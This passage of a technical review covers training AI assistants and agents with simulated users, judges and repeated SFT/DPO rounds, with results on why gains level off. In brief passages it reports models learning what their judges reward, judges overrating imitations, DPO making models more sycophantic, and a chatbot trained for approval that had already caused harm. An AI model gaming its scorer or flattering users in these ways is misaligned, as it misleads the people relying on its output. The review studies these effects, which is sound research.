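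The test ranked the assistants correctly but overstated the gain. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on plain role-play still scored 12 points above the untrained one, yet people had no preference between them. One likely reason is that the same judges supplied the training rewards and scored the test. Changing the simulated user can't reveal whether an assistant has merely learned what those judges reward.

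The second simulated user must also differ from the first in a way that tests whether the gains carry over. Testing the plain role-play assistant with the persona version shows a gap of only 5 points, because both users come from the same model and similar prompts. In the essay-reviewing study, most of the gain disappeared when a different model played the student.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to real, unfinished WildChat conversations, and the judges scored each reply. On WildBench it met 61.0 per cent of requirements, almost the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which tests the same skill, and the assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower in full simulated conversations. Developers with real conversation logs could build DPO pairs in the same way, and should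 use the result as a baseline to check whether simulating the user adds anything.

### What should hold for SFT and DPO

The main finding should also apply to SFT and DPO, because they too train on data shaped by the simulated user. If that user never loses patience, the successful conversations used for SFT include no examples of how to handle an impatient person, and the preference pairs used for DPO never contrast a good response to impatience with a bad one.

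The effects may differ in size with DPO. GRPO gave the assistant many chances to adapt to one simulated user. A single round of DPO on stored conversations gives it fewer, so training with an unrealistic user might do less harm and training with a realistic one might help less. The difference between the two methods should shrink with repeated rounds of DPO.

Realistic users could also make DPO pairs less reliable. Suppose an assistant attempts the same request twice, and the simulated user is patient in one conversation and irritable in the other. The difference in scores then partly reflects the user's mood, but DPO trains the assistant as if its responses caused the whole difference. Pairing the best and worst of several attempts makes this problem more likely, because extreme scores often involve luck. Suh and colleagues faced a similar problem with personas, and used the same persona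 for all five conversations that GRPO compared. DPO developers can do the same within each pair. For filtered fine-tuning, keeping the best attempt at each request is safer than ranking all conversations together.

### Filtered fine-tuning and an overgenerous judge

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence on SFT in *SOTOPIA-π*. They trained Mistral-7B to play characters with private goals in social situations, such as Samuel trying to persuade Mia to join a weekend trip. GPT-4 wrote the training scenarios and rated from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. The researchers used SFT on highly rated conversations between GPT-4 agents, on the top 20 per cent of Mistral's own conversations, or on both in that order.

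GPT-4 and human raters both judged 28 conversations per model from the hardest scenarios. A GPT-3.5 agent played the other character in every conversation, so the results compare GPT-4's ratings with human ratings but don't show how well the models would converse with people.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| SFT on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
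| SFT on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| SFT on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The best trained model gained 2.46 points when GPT-4 rated it, almost matching GPT-4's own score, but 1.40 points when people rated it, which left it about a point behind GPT-4. The gain in human ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), so the 28 conversations are better evidence that the model improved than of how much it improved.

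Training on GPT-4's conversations accounts for most of the growing disagreement. Mistral may have picked up features of GPT-4's style that GPT-4 rates highly as a judge. But GPT-4's own conversations show a smaller gap than the imitations, so the trained model may have copied the style better than the substance. Using a different model as the judge would help to test this. Filtered fine-tuning was enough to make the judge overrate a model trained on its selections, even without online reinforcement learning.

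### A role-playing user that did help

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used SFT, DPO and PPO with a role-playing simulated user and reported benefits for real people. These results are important contrary evidence, especially since Suh and colleagues borrowed CollabLLM's role-play prompt and its judge's scoring guide.

Wu and colleagues wanted an assistant to ask useful questions instead of guessing. They scored each possible reply by simulating the next few turns and evaluating the resulting conversation:

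$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\,1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the task, such as a correct maths answer. The second term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a model's rating of qualities such as engagement. A clarifying question brings little immediate reward but can score well if the user's answer leads to a better result.

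GPT-4o-mini played the user, and Llama 3.1 8B was the assistant. The offline versions trained on stored conversations. Online DPO continued from offline DPO, with the current assistant taking part in the simulations:

| Training | Document similarity to target | Interactivity when writing documents | Code passing tests, % | Maths correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 46 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
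| Prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 62 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| PPO, after SFT | 38.5 | 78 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

SFT did little better on the tasks than a prompt asking for the same behaviour. DPO did better, and online DPO scored at most a point higher than offline DPO on any task. The maths problems came from a set of 200, so one point there is at most two problems. The judge's interactivity rating rose far more than task success did.

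In the human study, 201 people each wrote a document with the original model, the prompted one or a trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people took 10.4 per cent less time. 56.9 per cent of the trained model's users gave document quality a top rating, compared with 39.3 per cent for the original. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

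Several differences could explain why role-play helped here but not in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. Wu and colleagues trained directly on tasks such as document writing, rewarded brevity as well as helpfulness, and scored each reply by the conversation that followed. Suh and colleagues trained a smaller assistant on general conversation and scored each conversation as a whole. Suh and colleagues' participants also saw two replies side by side, whereas each of Wu and colleagues' participants rated a single assistant. Training with role-playing users can produce gains that people notice, at least when the reward targets a specific weakness. *CollabLLM* didn't compare different simulated users, so a more realistic one might have worked better.

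### Good rankings from unreliable individual judgements

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on preference ratings from real people in 75 countries. Two years later, 530 of those participants held blind conversations with several models and preferred the DPO models to the original. The DPO models had also become more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user.

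Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real participants did. But they predicted individual choices much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and a reply's position on the screen influenced them more than it influenced real people.

As with GPT-4's essay grades, errors that largely cancel out in an average can still put the wrong reply first in a preference pair. A simulated user can therefore be reliable enough for comparing finished models but not for labelling their training data.

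### Building better simulated users

Most simulated users are still prompted assistant models, although *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) supports the earlier finding that good assistants play users poorly. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured one effect of this in customer service tasks, where a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with real people and 82 to 84 per cent when any of three leading models played the customer.

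Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter simulated user on human conversations and people's reports of what they were thinking at the time. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 difficult habits, such as changing the requirements bit by bit or failing to answer a clarifying question. They used GRPO to train agents against either this user or GPT-5.5, and tested the agents with nine other simulated users. Agents trained with the new user scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine test users. Turning the private thoughts generated by the new user into coaching notes during training raised the average to 31.1. The tests covered a broad set of simulated users but did not include real people.

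Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a simulator with written criticism. A judge explains what was unrealistic about an attempt, the model tries again with that advice, and GRPO trains on both attempts. Across ten tests of simulating people, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.726, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO. Those scores measure the simulator, not the assistants that might train with it, and Suh and colleagues found that only some measures of realism tracked the quality of the resulting assistant. Matching people's message lengths and ending conversations at the right point did, but matching their capitalisation did not.

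As in the shopping and therapy experiments, a simulated user can also supply the reward. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained 4-billion-parameter users to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each reply. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and tested it on WildBench:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met, % |
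|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8 |
| Role-play | separate judge | 39.8 |
| Role-play | its own ratings | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned | separate judge | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | separate judge | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | its own ratings | 41.4 |

Using the simulated user's own ratings worked as well as using a separate judge and took less than half the computation. The choice of simulated user mattered little. With a separate judge, fine-tuning the simulated user added only 0.8 points over role-play, compared with 5.1 in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The smaller simulated users or the turn-by-turn rewards may explain the difference, which suggests that the large advantage of fine-tuned simulated users depends on the rest of the training set-up.

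Tests with people can also show what a simulated user lacks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that some of an assistant's training with simulated users carried over to people. However, participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect that the simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture. The proposed explanation is that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. A better simulated user would therefore lose patience based on how much useful information it still had to give, as well as how many questions it had already answered.

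## How the gains are spread over the rounds

When developers repeat the loop, the best model usually comes from one of the first four rounds. Scores then level off or fall. The cases that ran more than one round compare as follows:

| Case | Scorer | Training | Rounds run | Best round | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop and laboratory (ETO) | Fixed rules | DPO | 3 or more | 2 | No lasting gain, then a decline |
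| Home (ETO) | Fixed rules | DPO | 3 or more | 1 | Fell below SFT |
| Shop, database and home (IPR) | Fixed rules | DPO with an SFT term | 5 | 3 or 4 | Fell, but stayed above SFT |
| Shop (CAFT) | Expert model with the answers | SFT on critiques | 2 | 2 | Not tested |
| Customer service (CAFT) | Expert model with the answers | SFT on critiques | 2 | 1 or 2 | Two of four models lost ground in round 2 |
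| Negotiation from scratch | Game rules | Filtered fine-tuning | 10 | Before 10 (cooperative game with people) | Levelled off or fell |
| Negotiation after a head start | Game rules | Filtered fine-tuning | 3 | 1 or 2 | Lower in round 3 |
| Crystals written as coordinates | Learned physics model | DPO | 3 | 1 for useful crystals, 3 for stable ones | Useful crystals became rarer |
| Clarifying questions (STaR-GATE) | Probability of an ideal answer | Filtered fine-tuning | 3 | 2 | No further gain |
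| Essay reviews, tested with a new simulated student | GPT-4's grade for a simulated revision | DPO | 3 | 1, if any | No better than SFT |
| Chatbot trained for approval | Simulated users' ratings | KTO | Until ratings levelled off | Highest-rated round | Training stopped, with harm already present |

The kind of scorer doesn't predict which round will be best. Models scored by fixed rules peaked anywhere from the first round to late in a ten-round run. The main exception to the early peak was the symmetry format that Xu and colleagues used for crystals, where the share of useful crystals kept improving as long as they kept raising the sampling temperature.

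### The share of the gain reached by each round

The number of the best round doesn't show how much the earlier rounds contributed. A simple measure is the share of the total gain that a model has reached by round $t$:

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{s_t - s_0}{s_{\text{best}} - s_0}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score after round $t$, $s_0$ is the score before the first round, and $s_{\text{best}}$ is the highest score in any round.

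Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, published a curve long enough to show how this works. They simulated people who moderate comments on a student forum or a restaurant review site. Each of the four simulated moderators followed fixed if-then rules. One rejected all profanity, for example, while another tolerated harsh language but not threats. In each step, the system invented difficult comments, the moderator identified wrong rulings and gave reasons, and a language model revised the written instructions. The model that applied those instructions never changed. Average accuracy over 80 runs was:

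| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.408 | 0.517 | 0.528 | 0.554 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.591 | 0.588 |
| Share of gain, % | 0 | 60 | 66 | 80 | 89 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 98 |

The first step produced about 60 per cent of the total gain, (0.517 − 0.408) / (0.591 − 0.408) = 0.109 / 0.183. The next six steps produced the other 40 per cent.

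No weights changed, so overfitting during training and drift from a reference model can't explain this curve. Lee and Kahng think the first revisions fixed straightforward problems, and what remained were comments close to the subtle boundaries of each moderator's rules. If fine-tuning also fixes the most common mistakes first, its gains will shrink even when the training works perfectly. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence of a fault in SFT or DPO. A sharp decline would need another explanation, since accuracy here barely fell after its peak.

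Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, also left the model's weights unchanged. An expert model read a selection of an agent's mistakes and wrote a short rule, which the agent could use when retrying a failed task. They repeated this ten times for each of 16 combinations of agent and benchmark. Average accuracy across the 16 rose from 28.9 per cent to 37.2 after the first iteration and peaked at 38.0 after the sixth, so about 91 per cent of the total gain came in the first iteration. Some of that early gain probably came from allowing a second attempt, a benefit that later iterations could not repeat.

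Only one of the 160 results fell below its starting score. However, the agent saw the rule only after failing without it, so a bad rule could not spoil a task the agent had already solved. This protection, rather than the frozen weights, may explain why scores so rarely fell.

Revising a prompt again may also add little. When the models in *RLPE* (2026) revised prompts they had written themselves, almost all of them gained less than 3 points on every benchmark.

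### Early and late gains in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning cases vary much more. These are the shares for the ones with enough published figures:

| Case and measure | Before | Round 1 | Best | Share after round 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, IPR | 67.2 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 20 |
| Shopping, IPR | 60.2 | 63.6 | 71.3 | 31 |
| Crystals as coordinates, stable | 7.20 | 10.35 | 15.94 | 36 |
| Shopping, CAFT with Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 72.1 | 77 |
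| Essay reviews, rated quality | 63.1 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 81 |
| Clarifying questions, SFT then DPO | 50.0 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 86 |
| Crystals as coordinates, useful | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 100 |

The two crystal rows come from the same three rounds of training. The first round produced about a third of the gain on one measure and all of it on the other. But the gain on the second measure was only 0.12 percentage points, so a high share can still mean a trivial improvement.

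The IPR results are an exception to the usual pattern, because Xiong and colleagues' agent made most of its progress after the first round, in both the shop and the home. However, their agent had already been through SFT on expert runs, and the first round's share of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. For ETO in the shop, SFT raised the untrained model's score from 17.9 to 63.1, and DPO raised it to 67.4. If SFT counts as the first round, it brought 91 per cent of the gain.

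The negotiation results show how unstable the measure can be. In cooperative self-play, the head start raised the score from 0.7 to 11.3, and the next three rounds gave 11.0, 11.4 and 10.8. The head start therefore brought 99 per cent of the gain from the untrained model to the best score. If the gain is counted from the head start instead, the total is only 0.1 points, and the first round's loss of 0.3 points gives it a share of −300 per cent. The measure is useful only when the total gain is much larger than the random variation between tests.

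The claim that gains come early is therefore more reliable for the whole process, including the first SFT, than for the later DPO rounds alone.

### Loops with exact checkers

Two projects on mathematics suggest that loops with exact checkers don't keep improving for longer than loops with simulators. This is evidence against simulator errors being the main reason for the plateau.

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The model had three separate goals: to shorten a proof, to divide it into more self-contained parts (modularity), or to name fewer outside results (dependencies). In each round, the model proposed rewrites, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and a program measured the improvement. Training then combined DPO with an SFT term on the better proof. The scores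 are average improvements over the original proofs, using the best of 16 attempts:

| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

The first round brought 31, 40 and 54 per cent of the gains on the three measures. By the end of the second round, these shares had risen to 87, 93 and 100 per cent. Each measure lost between a quarter and just over a third of its gain in the round after its peak.

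The share of the length gain reached by the first round also depends on the starting point. The model scored only 0.118 on length without the extra information about each proof that Ahuja and colleagues added to its prompt. If the gain is measured from that score, the share is 69 per cent instead of 31, although much of the improvement up to that round came from the prompt.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, used online reinforcement learning instead of SFT or DPO, but still worked in distinct rounds. They gave the model maths problems it had failed to solve, along with the answers, and had it write reasoning that led to each answer. The model then practised with fewer and fewer of those reasoning steps visible, until it had to solve the problem alone. A program checked the final answers. The average scores on six maths benchmarks were:

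| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

All three models peaked in the second round, and the weakest, Llama, ended below its starting score. The paper suggests that Llama could not write good enough reasoning even when it had the answer. The two stronger models gained more in the second round than in the first. But all three had already been trained with GRPO, which raised their averages by 9 to 11 points, so the largest gains again came before these rounds.

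The changes between rounds are also small enough that a few problems can account for much of a gain. About three-quarters of R1-Qwen's gain in the second round came from two short competition tests, where it solved three more problems out of 40 and one more out of 30.

A third maths result, from *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), follows a similar pattern. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.5 per cent after SFT, then 58.6, 61.2, 62.1 and 61.0 per cent over four further rounds. The first two of these rounds brought 86 per cent of the gain from 55.5 to the peak of 62.1.

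Exact checking therefore doesn't prevent a plateau, or even a decline. It does rule out one source of misleading scores, because a false proof can't pass Lean however many attempts the model makes. But it can't guarantee that the goal is good, and Ahuja and colleagues did not ask the people who maintain proof libraries whether they preferred the rewritten proofs.

### Repetition without selection

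Training a model repeatedly on its own outputs does not by itself improve it. Roe and colleagues gave their models seven traits, such as sycophancy and superstitious optimism, then used SFT to train them on their own unselected outputs, in some runs for 20 cycles. The traits mostly faded or held steady. The researchers counted a trait as amplified only if, in the fourth cycle or later, GPT-4o-mini rated its strength at least 15 points above the initial level on a 100-point scale.

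The exceptions often disappeared when the experiment was repeated or slightly changed. Optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create the trait, but faded when they used 26. When they repeated the later cycles ten times with new random seeds, optimism did not grow in any run, and sycophancy grew in five. When they also retrained the model that started the sequence, none of the original increases returned. In a version that trained on free-form documents instead of replies, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait.

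Under DPO, traits grew across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the latest model. The model often remained coherent, so the change could be harder to notice than the strings of emojis that some SFT runs produced. Restarting from the original model prevented this growth except when the researchers combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle. In that case, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

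A short calculation shows why selection matters. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's outputs succeed at a task. A filter keeps a fraction $k_1$ of the successes and $k_0$ of the failures. The share of successes in the new training set, $p'$, is then given by:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{k_1}{k_0}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the filter keeps successes and failures at the same rate, $k_1$ equals $k_0$ and $p'$ equals $p$, so a model that copies the training set perfectly has the same success rate as before. If the filter keeps successes twice as often as failures, the odds of success double each round, and such a model, starting at 20 per cent, moves to 33, 50 and then 67 per cent.

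Roe and colleagues deliberately designed their DPO pairs to favour the trait. When developers use a simulator's scores to choose examples or label pairs, the scores likewise determine which behaviour training strengthens, and the effect can build up over repeated rounds.

This suggests that a useful control for simulation training would be to train another copy of the model on the same number of its own outputs, chosen at random. Any improvement in that copy would not come from the simulator's scores. Roe and colleagues studied traits rather than skills and used small datasets, so their results don't replace such a test.

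### How reported curves mislead

Choosing the best round by its test score makes both the gain and the later decline look larger than they are. Suppose training raises a model's true score from 60 to 70 in the first round, and the true score stays at 70 for four more rounds. If each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five results will be about 72.3 on average. The first round will seem to have brought only about 81 per cent of the gain. The highest result has a one-in-five chance of coming in the last round, so four times out of five the curve will appear to peak and then decline.

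*SynAct* probably shows this effect. Across its 16 settings, the median share of the gain reached after the first iteration was 69 per cent, compared with 91 per cent when the scores are averaged across settings before picking the best iteration. Picking the best of ten noisy results would create this gap, though some settings may also really have improved later than others. Thirteen of the 16 settings peaked after the third iteration, but about 11 would have done so by chance if all ten iterations had been equally good.

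ETO may have a similar problem. For each simulator, Song and colleagues reported the round at which the score peaked. That round would usually be chosen on a development set, but they used ScienceWorld's original development set as one of their test sets.

It is safer to choose the best round using one set of tasks and report its score on another. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents repeatedly select data and train small models, did this with separate groups of benchmarks. The average score rose by 2.3 points with one agent system and 0.6 with another, but fell by 0.3 with a third. An earlier model was often better than the last.

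Gains also shrink near the top of a scale, even if selection works equally well in every round. With the filter that doubles the odds of success, a model that starts at 50 per cent rises to 67, 80, 89 and 94 per cent over four rounds, so its gain per round falls from 17 points to 5. A model that starts at 10 per cent rises to 18, 31, 47 and 64 per cent, with its largest gains in the later rounds. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on where the model starts.

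Liao and colleagues measured the correlation between the number of completed rounds and the model's score with people in the semi-competitive negotiation game. It was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 among those that ended in agreement. Scores rose mainly because more games ended in a deal, so the gains had to level off as failed games became rare, unless the deals themselves improved.

Rounds also contain different amounts of data. In the first round of semi-competitive self-play, only about 34 games ended in agreement, so at most 68 records could pass the filter. Later rounds could supply several hundred. In ETO, later rounds supplied fewer pairs because there were fewer failures. Andukuri and colleagues simulated 125,000 conversations per round, compared with 500 games in the negotiation study. Plotting scores against the number of simulated runs or training updates would make the results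 easier to compare.

A curve from a single run may not be repeatable, and combining several runs can hide what happened in each. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) followed successive generations of self-taught models. Across several runs, the first step gained 49 test problems and lost 7, and the second gained 83 and lost 8. The third gained 59 and lost 50, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even the first two results don't prove that any one run improved twice, because the combined score would also rise both times if one run improved only in the first step and another only in the second. The paper therefore recommends testing whether each run keeps improving.

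Many curves end too early to show a plateau. Every round needs new simulations and more training, so developers often stop after two or three. If the last round is also the best, the full gain is unknown and the first round's share of it may be overstated. In the shop, IPR raised the score from 60.2 to 63.6 in the first round and to 63.7 in the second. The first round accounted for 97 per cent of the gain at that point, but only 31 per cent after three more rounds.

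Stopping early can also hide a later collapse. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports two rounds of preference training in its main results and two more as a check. In one version, accuracy rose from 27.3 to 35.1 per cent over the first two rounds, then fell to 6.7 in the third. In another, accuracy peaked in the fourth round, but the number of distinct outputs per 100 had fallen from 82 in the second round to 5 in the fourth.

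## Why the gains level off, and what has moved the ceiling

Gains can level off for at least five reasons: the model's outputs become too similar to select from, informative comparisons run out, easy tasks fill the training data, the same tasks are repeated, or the scorer rewards the wrong outputs. Researchers have tested a remedy for each, mostly on maths, medical questions and tool use, where a program can check the answer.

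### Less variation to select from

A loop improves a model by favouring its better outputs over its worse ones, so it needs outputs of different quality. The mathematics behind DPO shows how much depends on this. As explained earlier, DPO trades the expected score of a model $\pi$ against its distance from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

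Here $r$ is the score, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The ideal solution, from which Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, begin their analysis, is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

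The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

If the developers make $\pi^*$ the new reference and repeat the process, they reweight its probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ again. After $T$ exact rounds, the model is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{Tr(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. A single round with $\beta/T$ would give the same result, so five exact rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ are equivalent to one at $\beta = 0.1$. Repetition therefore only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

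The gain from loosening it further depends on how much the scores still vary. Write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, or $T/\beta$ after $T$ rounds. The first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\eta$ is the expected score and the second is the variance, so

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[r^2] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r]^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\eta(r)$$

On a pass-or-fail task with success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50 per cent and close to zero at either end. Each round multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, or 7.39 when $\beta$ is 0.5:

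| Success rate at the start, % | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88 | 98 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 28 | 74 | 96 |

The model that starts at 50 per cent makes most of its progress in the first round. The one that starts at 5 per cent gains 23 percentage points in the first round, 46 in the second and 21 in the third. It gains most in the second round because its attempts vary most then.

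These idealised calculations assume that training reaches the exact solution and accounts for every possible output, including those the model almost never produces. In practice, DPO has no such endpoint when a simulator always ranks the success above the failure, because the loss keeps falling as the margin between them grows. The number of training steps then determines how far a round moves the model.

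In practice, training also reduces variety in a way the formula doesn't predict. Exact reweighting preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good outputs. But a developer who draws ten samples will usually miss an output with a probability of one in a thousand, so training directly reinforces only the more common good outputs.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses loops in which each round's model generates the samples for the next round and serves as its reference model. When the preferences follow a consistent order, large updates on the model's own samples can drive it towards a single extreme answer. When preferences run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model can swing between answers indefinitely. The paper mainly studies a close relative of DPO and reports similar behaviour in DPO itself.

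Circular preferences could arise when a simulated person compares two outputs at a time, but not when a simulator gives every output a number, so narrowing is the more likely problem with numerical scores. Chen and colleagues prove that training converges under certain settings. The main controls are how much of the data comes from the current model and how fully each round replaces the reference model.

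*TPMM-DPO* tested a remedy of this kind, using a merger of several earlier models as the reference instead of the latest one. The measure was the win rate against GPT-4.1-nano, adjusted for the length of the replies:

| Reference for the next round | Result in round 3 |
|---|---|
| Latest model | 23.4 (after a peak of 28.7 in round 2) |
| Simple average of earlier models | 31.6 |
| Average with learned weights | 38.8 |

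The choice of reference made a 15-point difference by the third round and removed the decline. The best version was still improving when the experiment ended, so the results don't show where it would level off. Raising the sampling temperature, as the crystal project did, also restores variation but produces more failed samples.

Gains can level off even when the outputs don't collapse into a few kinds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used up to six rounds of DPO to train a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. The first few rounds brought large gains and later rounds brought smaller ones, but the model barely drifted towards generic answers. SFT on only the better reconstruction from each pair gained little, so most of DPO's gains depended on the contrast with the worse one.

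### Informative comparisons run out

If each attempt at a pass-or-fail task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that ten independent attempts include both a success and a failure, and so yield a preference pair, is $1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}$:

| Success rate on the task, % | Chance of a pair from 10 attempts, % | From 100 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.8 | almost 100 |
| 95 | 40 | 99 |
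| 99 | 10 | 63 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time also yields a pair only one time in ten. Taking more samples helps, but for tasks that the model solves 99 per cent of the time, ten times as much simulation makes only about six times as many of them usable. The shortage can also be worse than the average success rate suggests. A model with 80 per cent success might solve four-fifths of its tasks on every attempt and the rest never, which would leave no pairs.

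In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for three rounds on medical exam questions and school maths, using ten attempts per question. Under filtered fine-tuning, the average number of kept solutions rose from 44,700 to 51,000 and then 53,600, as the improved models solved more questions. Under DPO, the number of pairs rose from 22,700 to 27,500, then fell to 20,500 in the third round. Average accuracy in that round rose only from 67.96 to 68.00 per cent. The timing is consistent with a shortage of failed attempts to learn from, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

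Each pair also loses its pull as training goes on. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin $m$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. It starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks towards zero as the model separates the two outputs. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats training as effectively over once this pull drops to a small threshold $\tau$, which happens at a margin of

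$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.01, the final margin is about 8 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 22 when it is 0.1 and 28 when it is 0.05. When $\beta$ is 0.02, the final margin is zero, because the pull is already at the threshold when training begins. Lowering $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further only up to a point. The formula is a rough guide for a single pair, but it helps explain why a new round with an updated reference can achieve what more steps with the old reference can't, since updating the reference resets every margin to zero.

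New pairs may still have little to teach. When one model writes both outputs, they tend to improve together and grow more alike. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, tried to preserve the contrast by using real failures. They took about 11,000 conversations in which a user had been dissatisfied with a chatbot's reply and kept that reply as the worse output in every round. The current model wrote a new better output after seeing the user's reaction. For comparison, they ran ordinary repeated DPO, in which the current model also wrote the worse output, without seeing the reaction. Scores on WildBench were:

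| Model | Before the rounds | Repeated DPO: round 1 | Round 2 | DRIFT: round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1 | 46.3 | 46.2 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.9 | 52.3 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

Only the source of the worse output differed, and that determined whether training helped or hurt. The second round still added less than the first for both models. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the larger model's win rate fell from 48.6 to 45.3 per cent in DRIFT's second round, so DRIFT has not stopped the gains from levelling off.

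A simulation loop could copy the idea by keeping failures from earlier rounds. This could backfire, since training on pairs from an archive of other models' games lowered the model's scores in the dialogue games of Horst and colleagues. But the rejected replies in DRIFT also came from another model, so old or borrowed failures can sometimes be useful. This probably depends on whether the model being trained still makes similar mistakes.

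Shi and colleagues used theory to look for better pairs. They mix ordinary pairs with pairs in which training has already made one output more likely and the other less likely. In their simplified setting, the model reaches the ideal solution much faster with this mix than with uniformly chosen pairs. A practical version beat standard DPO by 7.4 per cent on a safety dataset with the same amount of computation.

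### Easy tasks crowd out hard ones

Filtered fine-tuning doesn't need failed attempts, but it has a different imbalance. If a model attempts every task 16 times, a task it always solves contributes 16 examples and a task it solves once contributes one. The next model then trains mostly on tasks the previous model already did well.

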